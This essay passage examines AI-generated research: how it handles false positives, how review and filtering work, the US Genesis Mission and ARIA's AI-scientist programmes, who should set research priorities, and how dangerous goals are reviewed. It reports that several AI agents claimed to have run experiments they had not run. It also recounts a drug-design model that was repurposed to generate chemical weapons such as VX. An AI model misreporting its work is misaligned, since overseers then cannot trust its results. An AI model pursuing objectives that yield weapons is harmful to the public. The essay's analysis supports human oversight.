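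Registering a hypothesis means recording the prediction and the planned analysis before seeing the result. SourcePulse's *ape-papers* reports that APE stores its research plans with timestamps before the analysis begins. In *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, the economist Jason Furman describes Paperwright, a system he built that does the same. It writes a whole paper from a topic, often given in a single line. One of its papers found no detectable change in household electricity prices after a county's first data centre opened. Someone looking for significant results might have discarded that finding.

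Registration prevents a system from changing its prediction to fit the result. But a machine can register 10,000 predictions as easily as one, and the tests will still produce 495 false positives. When the data already exist, a timestamp also can't prove that nobody looked at them before writing the plan. Suchak and colleagues suggest that data providers issue access keys and application numbers, as the UK Biobank does. A provider could then compare the date of a plan with the date the researchers first got the data.

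Disclosing failed runs gives readers the number that they most need. Suppose they know that a system ran 10,000 tests, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent error rate, and got 575 positive results. If T of the hypotheses are true, then

575 = 0.8T + 0.05(10,000 − T)

and so T is 100. Readers can work out that about 80 of the 575 positive results are real, even though they can't tell which. If they see only the 575 successes, they can't work out anything of the sort. An automated system already keeps a log of its runs, so disclosure should be cheap, and APE releases its failures publicly. The difficulty is enforcement, because someone who wants to hide failures can delete the log.

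Registration and disclosure do not make a study correct. APE's papers had both, and the verifier still found severe errors in 84 per cent of them. Automated review can catch some of those errors but miss others, and it reveals little about a paper's importance. The automated reviewer built for The AI Scientist, for instance, would have accepted about half the papers that a conference had rejected.

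Paying people to check research is the most expensive remedy. At $100 an hour, sorting the 575 findings would cost $287,500, or almost $36,000 for each worthwhile one. If the producers of the papers had to pay, they would again have a reason to choose hypotheses carefully, though a flat fee would be hardest on researchers with little funding. The Unjournal, a project that pays experts to evaluate social science research publicly, first selects work that it considers likely to have an impact. Selecting for importance before paying for a check is the only one of these approaches that deals directly with trivial findings. The Unjournal's *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a test, starting with 59 papers, of how closely GPT-5 Pro's reviews match those of the project's experts.

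### Would better filters make the volume harmless?

Readers can ignore bad papers. If search tools and automated checks keep improving, a million more poor papers may do no more harm than a million more dull web pages, and the larger pool will contain more good papers.

There is some evidence that AI search can lead readers to work they would otherwise have missed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added GPT-4 to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3 per cent more often, relative to people who came through Google. These readers also opened newer and less-cited papers.

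Checks for errors are also getting better and cheaper. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on 4,452 sets of published data and code, far more than people could have examined by hand. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 per cent). With so many flagged, a reader learns little from a flag alone about which articles to ignore, and someone has to decide which discrepancies matter. Refine's check of 100 economics papers similarly produced 4,158 issues, and a human reviewer helped look for the serious ones.

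Errors of reasoning are harder to catch than errors of calculation. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several AI models four published theory papers with known errors, and no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). Toda still argues that a competent person working with a leading model can do better than current peer review.

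Predicting which findings will hold up is harder still. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports on a contest to do this automatically. It scores entries by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding replicated and 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The best entries scored just below that. The organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before they consider the method a workable way to evaluate research.

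The two models that rated ideas for Li come closest to a filter for importance. They ranked the papers in largely similar order but differed on how many were good. One put 22.9 per cent of the AI papers in its top category, meant for ideas worthy of the leading journals. The other gave the AI papers an average probability of 2.1 per cent of belonging there. A reader with time for ten papers needs only the ranking, so such a filter could already be useful. But the models' standard for a good idea came from the prestige of the journals that published earlier work, so they may underrate a valuable question that those journals have neglected.

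A filter also has to improve as the average paper gets worse. Suppose a filter passes 80 per cent of worthwhile findings and 10 per cent of the rest. Applied to the original 575 findings, it reduces the experts' work from 359 to 49 hours per worthwhile finding. Suppose cheaper research then leads people to test less likely hypotheses, so that 0.1 per cent are true instead of 1 per cent. With the same filter, experts would need about 400 hours per worthwhile finding, more than the 359 they originally needed without a filter. To get back to 49 hours, the filter would have to pass only about 1 per cent of the rest instead of 10 per cent.

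Staff and volunteers at arXiv have to deal with a paper before anyone can search for it, so even a very good filter for readers comes too late to help them. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

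## Public programmes that choose goals for AI science

Filters sort findings after the research has been funded, but public funders can decide beforehand which problems AI systems should work on. The US government and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) both fund research with AI. American officials wrote a list of national challenges and invited scientists to tackle them, while ARIA asked applicants to name their own problems and allowed an AI system to write the application.

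### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump issued the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines supercomputers, government data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. The order also sets out how to choose problems for the platform, and gives only government officials a part in that process. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges of national importance, in fields such as critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and work with other agencies to expand it. Each year the secretary must update the list to reflect progress, new national needs and the administration's research priorities.

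The department published 26 challenges in February 2026. *DOE Launches 26 Challenges to Advance the Genesis Mission*, a reprint of its announcement, gives "measurable benefits for the American people" as one reason for selecting them. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, said a suitable problem probably has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model gets better at it with more data and a larger size. This criterion helps predict whether AI will make progress on a problem, but not whether anyone needs the answer. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) also describes the challenges as "stress tests" for the platform.

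The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* explains the problem behind each challenge, how AI might help, why the department is well placed to act and how the country would benefit. The last seven challenges all concern nuclear weapons, nuclear security or nuclear research, and no challenge's title mentions a disease. Some entries set numerical targets, though the one on critical minerals does not. For example, AI should at least halve the time it takes to deploy nuclear reactors, and improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10 per cent.

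In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects after merit review. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. In October the department added 12 awards worth $159 million in total, which helped bring the number of projects to 297.

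Most of what officials had reported by late November concerned resources. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports commitments of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, partly in computing time and access to models. Gil has also cited an AI simulation of the power grid that runs 1,000 times faster, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report in AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*. This speedup is useful if slow simulations were delaying decisions about the grid.

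The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. Whether it succeeds will depend on what counts as output. If officials counted papers, they could get much of the way to the target by running a few copies of the system that wrote 1,000 economics papers. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that one measure Gil has proposed is the creation of frontier models tailored to science. Such models are a means of doing research, so creating them would not in itself show that research output had grown.

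Whether Genesis takes money from other research is also disputed. The White House's senior science official told Congress in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Gil has rejected reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. In Congress, both chambers turned down a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed capping Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million.

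### From a national challenge to a testable hypothesis

The critical minerals challenge shows how many decisions come before an agent has anything to test. One of the October awards, announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), went to AXIS, a project led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It will use AI to design better electrochemical processes for extracting rare-earth elements from American sources. Manufacturers need these elements for strong magnets. The last three rows of the table illustrate what such a project might do.

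| Level | Content | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Priority field | Critical materials | The president |
| Challenge | Depend less on foreign supplies of critical minerals | Energy Department officials |
| Project | Extract rare earths electrochemically from American sources | Scientists propose it, and reviewers and officials select it |
| Research question | Which molecules best separate dysprosium from neodymium? | Scientists, perhaps with software |
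| Testable hypothesis | An electrode coated with molecule X favours dysprosium over neodymium by a factor of at least five | Software could propose it |
| Objective function | The separation factor | Scientists choose it, and software tries to raise it |

Rare earths are hard to separate because their ions usually have the same charge and are almost the same size. A ligand is a molecule that binds to a metal. AXIS is looking for redox-active ligands, which can gain or lose electrons. This can change how tightly they hold the metal, so a voltage could make an electrode pick up one element and later release it. The separation factor is

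β = (dysprosium/neodymium on the electrode) / (dysprosium/neodymium in the solution)

Suppose a solution contains equal amounts of both metals, and each stage captures only a small part of them. If the process dissolves what it has captured and repeats the step, the share of dysprosium after n stages is

βⁿ / (1 + βⁿ)

Reaching 99.2 per cent purity takes three stages with β = 5 and seven with β = 2. An agent could therefore help by finding a ligand with a higher β, and a laboratory could check the result.

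But β doesn't measure whether the ligand survives a thousand cycles, what it costs to make, or how well it works with the iron and aluminium in real ore. Even a ligand that did well on all of these would not reduce imports if foreign producers could undercut the price. The choice of project also excluded replacing critical minerals altogether, which the department's description of the challenge includes and which SAGA tried to do when it designed magnets without rare earths. An agent assigned to search for ligands can't switch to designing magnets, even if that would serve the country better.

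### ARIA's AI scientists

ARIA's *AI Scientist Call* (2025) offered up to £500,000 each to about five or six teams that already had a working AI scientist. Each team had to propose one problem it expected its system to solve and a harder one that the system might fail to solve. ARIA suggested examples, including drug targets in women's health, but did not require applicants to use them. It welcomed proposals written by AI systems, as long as applicants stated what people had contributed.

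ARIA judged applications on four criteria: the system's abilities and degree of automation, the quality of the research problem, what ARIA would learn, and cost. The second criterion covers whether the problem is novel, ambitious, clearly defined, "potentially impactful" and suited to the system. Social benefit is therefore part of only one criterion, which makes sense for an exploratory programme whose main purpose is to find out what AI scientists can do. ARIA's chief technology officer says in *Why we're exploring AI Scientists* (Rowstron, 2025) that the most valuable outcome might be to see a system work out why an experiment failed and design a better one.

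The call drew 245 applications, more than any earlier ARIA call. ARIA's *AI in Science* reports that the agency doubled the budget to £6 million and funded 12 nine-month projects. One team includes Edison Scientific, which developed Kosmos, and Mathieu Bourdenx of University College London, who used Kosmos to study ageing neurons. They are now studying why lysosomes, the parts of a cell that break down waste, fail with age. Other projects deal with cancer vaccines, batteries and display materials.

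The early results are promising but hard to assess. According to the summary of Foresight Institute's podcast *What happens when you let an AI run a science lab*, Rowstron pointed to personalised cancer vaccines designed by AI and to molecules that stimulate an immune response to new viruses. Designing a vaccine is still a long way from showing that it helps patients. In a broader test, nine AI agents worked on open research questions from US national laboratories, though not necessarily from the Genesis list. None of their 135 submissions met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, according to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder. Several agents claimed to have run experiments that they had not run.

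### Should the public choose?

Officials chose the Genesis challenges, and applicants chose ARIA's problems. The philosopher Philip Kitcher would want the people affected by research to have a larger role. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he describes an ideal called well-ordered science, in which the research agenda matches what a group representing the range of perspectives in a society would choose. The group's members would start with their own preferences, learn from scientists what different lines of research might achieve, and hear what the other members need. They would then revise their preferences and agree on how to divide the resources and on moral limits to the research, voting if they could not reach agreement. The meeting doesn't have to take place, and Kitcher rejects a simple vote based on uninformed preferences.

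The strongest evidence for involving the public is that researchers and patients often want different things. Tallon, Chard and Dieppe compared their research priorities for knee osteoarthritis in 2000. More than 80 per cent of the randomised trials tested drugs, but only 9 per cent of patients wanted more research on drugs. AI could widen this gap, because it makes searching for molecules much cheaper but helps less with research on physiotherapy or surgery.

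Endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, is another example. In an April 2026 update on its *AI in Science* page, ARIA asks whether AI can shorten drug development for it, which would be welcome because medicine has long neglected the condition. But the ten research priorities that patients and clinicians in the UK and Ireland agreed on in 2017 included both finding a cure and educating health professionals better so that women would be diagnosed sooner. A system built to find drugs would never propose research on that second priority.

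Kitcher also wants the interests of people who might suffer from research to be considered. One example in the book is research into inborn differences between social groups. The evidence is often ambiguous, prejudiced readers are likely to make too much of it, and the harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged. Kitcher thinks researchers may have a duty to avoid such work, but opposes banning it, partly because a ban could make the claims look like suppressed truths.

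Genesis arguably has more legitimacy than a list drawn up by a company, because Americans choose their priorities through an elected president and Congress. But voters rarely choose a president based on specific research topics such as rare-earth ligands, and the order includes no step in which the people affected learn about the options and say what they need.

### Or should machines explore everything?

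The biologist Hiroaki Kitano would rely much less on anyone's priorities. His Nobel Turing Challenge, which a 2021 paper sets out in detail, is to build a highly autonomous system by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Human scientists stress asking the right question because they have time to test only a few. A machine that could generate and test hypotheses on a huge scale could explore as many as possible without guessing which ones matter, and people could discover their value later.

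Many historical examples support this argument. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park because he was curious about life at high temperatures. An enzyme from one of these bacteria later made it practical to automate DNA copying, which laboratories now use to diagnose infections and identify criminals. A panel choosing research to improve medical diagnosis in 1965 would have been very unlikely to fund a study of hot springs. Stanley and Lehman base their case against ambitious objectives on similar stories.

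More systematic evidence comes from Comroe and Dripps, who in 1976 traced the research behind major advances in treating heart and lung disease and found that 41 per cent of the key papers had no clinical aim when they were written. However, they started with successes and worked backwards, so their figure does not show how much basic research leads to no such advance. Even the Genesis list justifies a challenge in fundamental physics partly by saying that faster breakthroughs could affect technology and quality of life "in unforeseen ways".

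Kitano's argument depends on how close to exhaustive the search can be. A library of 10,000 compounds contains about 50 million pairs. A robot that tested 1,000 pairs a day, roughly Adam's rate for yeast experiments, would need 137 years to test them all, and testing every group of three would take more than 450,000 years. ARIA regards the physical capacity to test ideas as the new bottleneck. Pillar VC's *William Bolton*, a page about a research fellow's work on AI scientists, similarly concludes that filtering ideas is now the limiting factor. Experiments have to be prioritised, and a computable measure of curiosity would be one more way to do that.

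The search may also be narrower than it looks. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) examines whether current models can infer new rules of nature or only simple consequences of what they have already seen. If they can infer only simple consequences, they could test millions of hypotheses and still miss the unfamiliar ones that make Kitano's proposal attractive.

Kitano is therefore most persuasive about mathematics and simulation, where tests use few resources and trying one more hypothesis displaces very little. Kitcher's argument is stronger where research uses scarce laboratories, patients or public money, because exploring one thing means leaving something else undone. But Kitcher's ideal group relies on experts to forecast what research will achieve, and Kitano distrusts those forecasts. The group could allow for this by reserving a share of laboratory time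 for work with no stated use. The people outside the laboratory who pay for that time have a good claim to a say in how large the share should be.

### Putting social value into a score

Whoever sets the priorities, a system that picks its own projects needs some way to apply them. One simple approach is to estimate

net value = Δp × B − C − q × H

Here Δp is how much the project raises the chance of a useful answer, B is the benefit of that answer, C is the cost, q is the chance that the project leads to serious harm, and H is the size of that harm. All five are hard to estimate.

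The estimated benefit depends on whom the system counts and how it measures their gains. Measuring benefit by expected sales would favour the illnesses of rich people. Health economists often use disability-adjusted life years, which add years lost to early death to years lived with illness, weighted by severity. This measure counts a poor patient's pain the same as a rich patient's, but someone still has to set the severity weights, and there is no comparable unit for understanding dark matter. An answer also brings no benefit until someone uses it. For unforeseen uses, the best available estimate may be the average return on similar past research, which can't distinguish research on Yellowstone's bacteria from research on any other microbe.

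Neglectedness enters through Δp. Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem. If nobody else is working on it, the project raises the chance of a solution by 20 percentage points. If ten other teams each have an independent 20 per cent chance, the project adds only

0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

or 2 percentage points. The answer to the crowded problem would have to be worth about nine times as much to justify the same effort. (This leaves out the value of reaching an answer sooner.)

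A system could estimate how crowded a problem is from papers and grants, but these don't show unpublished work, and a problem may be neglected because the people who looked at it found it hopeless. Gil's preference for problems where results improve with more data would also count against neglected problems, which tend to have little data because nobody has paid to collect more. A funder that requires good scaling will therefore often pass over them.

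Costs are easier to measure, at least for computing. But an hour on a national laboratory's X-ray source also displaces the work another team would have done with it, and an agent's budget rarely includes the time experts spend checking results. Gil told Wilkinson that making existing datasets usable by AI still takes a huge amount of effort. If all of that effort is counted against the first project, the system may never choose it, even though many later projects would use the same data.

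### Goals to refuse or review

Risk is the hardest term to estimate, and treating it as just another cost to subtract is dangerous. Suppose a project has an expected benefit of £2 million after costs, and misuse of its results could cause £1 billion of damage. If the chance of misuse is 0.01 per cent, the expected harm is £100,000 and the project looks worthwhile. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected harm is £10 million, which exceeds the benefit. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of 100, and a system that ranks thousands of projects will tend to pick those whose risks it has underestimated. It would be safer for people to review potentially dangerous goals before the system ranks anything.

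A small change to an objective can make a project dangerous. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported reversing one part of a drug-design program so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. A system like SAGA, which can rewrite its own objectives, therefore needs a review when it changes them as well as one at the start.

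Reviewing research after it is done is often too late. By 2011, two laboratories had modified bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked them to withhold key details from publication, then changed its advice a few months later. The laboratories already had the knowledge, so the board could only advise on who else should get it.

The Genesis order mostly deals with danger by controlling access. It requires vetting of users and compliance with classification and export rules, but has no test for whether a goal is too dangerous to pursue. One of the department's challenges calls for AI agents that "invent and test" new ways of purifying plutonium and pass only the best to scientists for review. A nuclear weapons laboratory has legitimate reasons to want this, and would not release the results. But on that description, the agents test methods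 before a scientist reviews them, so someone needs to approve the range of permitted methods in advance. None of ARIA's four selection criteria mentions misuse, although its awards were subject to due diligence.

Refusal makes sense for a goal whose main use is to cause mass harm. Many other goals need a reviewer's judgment, because vaccine developers, for example, also have to study how pathogens spread. In 2004 the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiment that should get extra review, such as those that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. Such a list is a useful start, but an agent can divide a dangerous aim into tasks that each look harmless. Reviewers need to see the whole plan, and at least some of them should come from outside the laboratory that hopes to publish the result.
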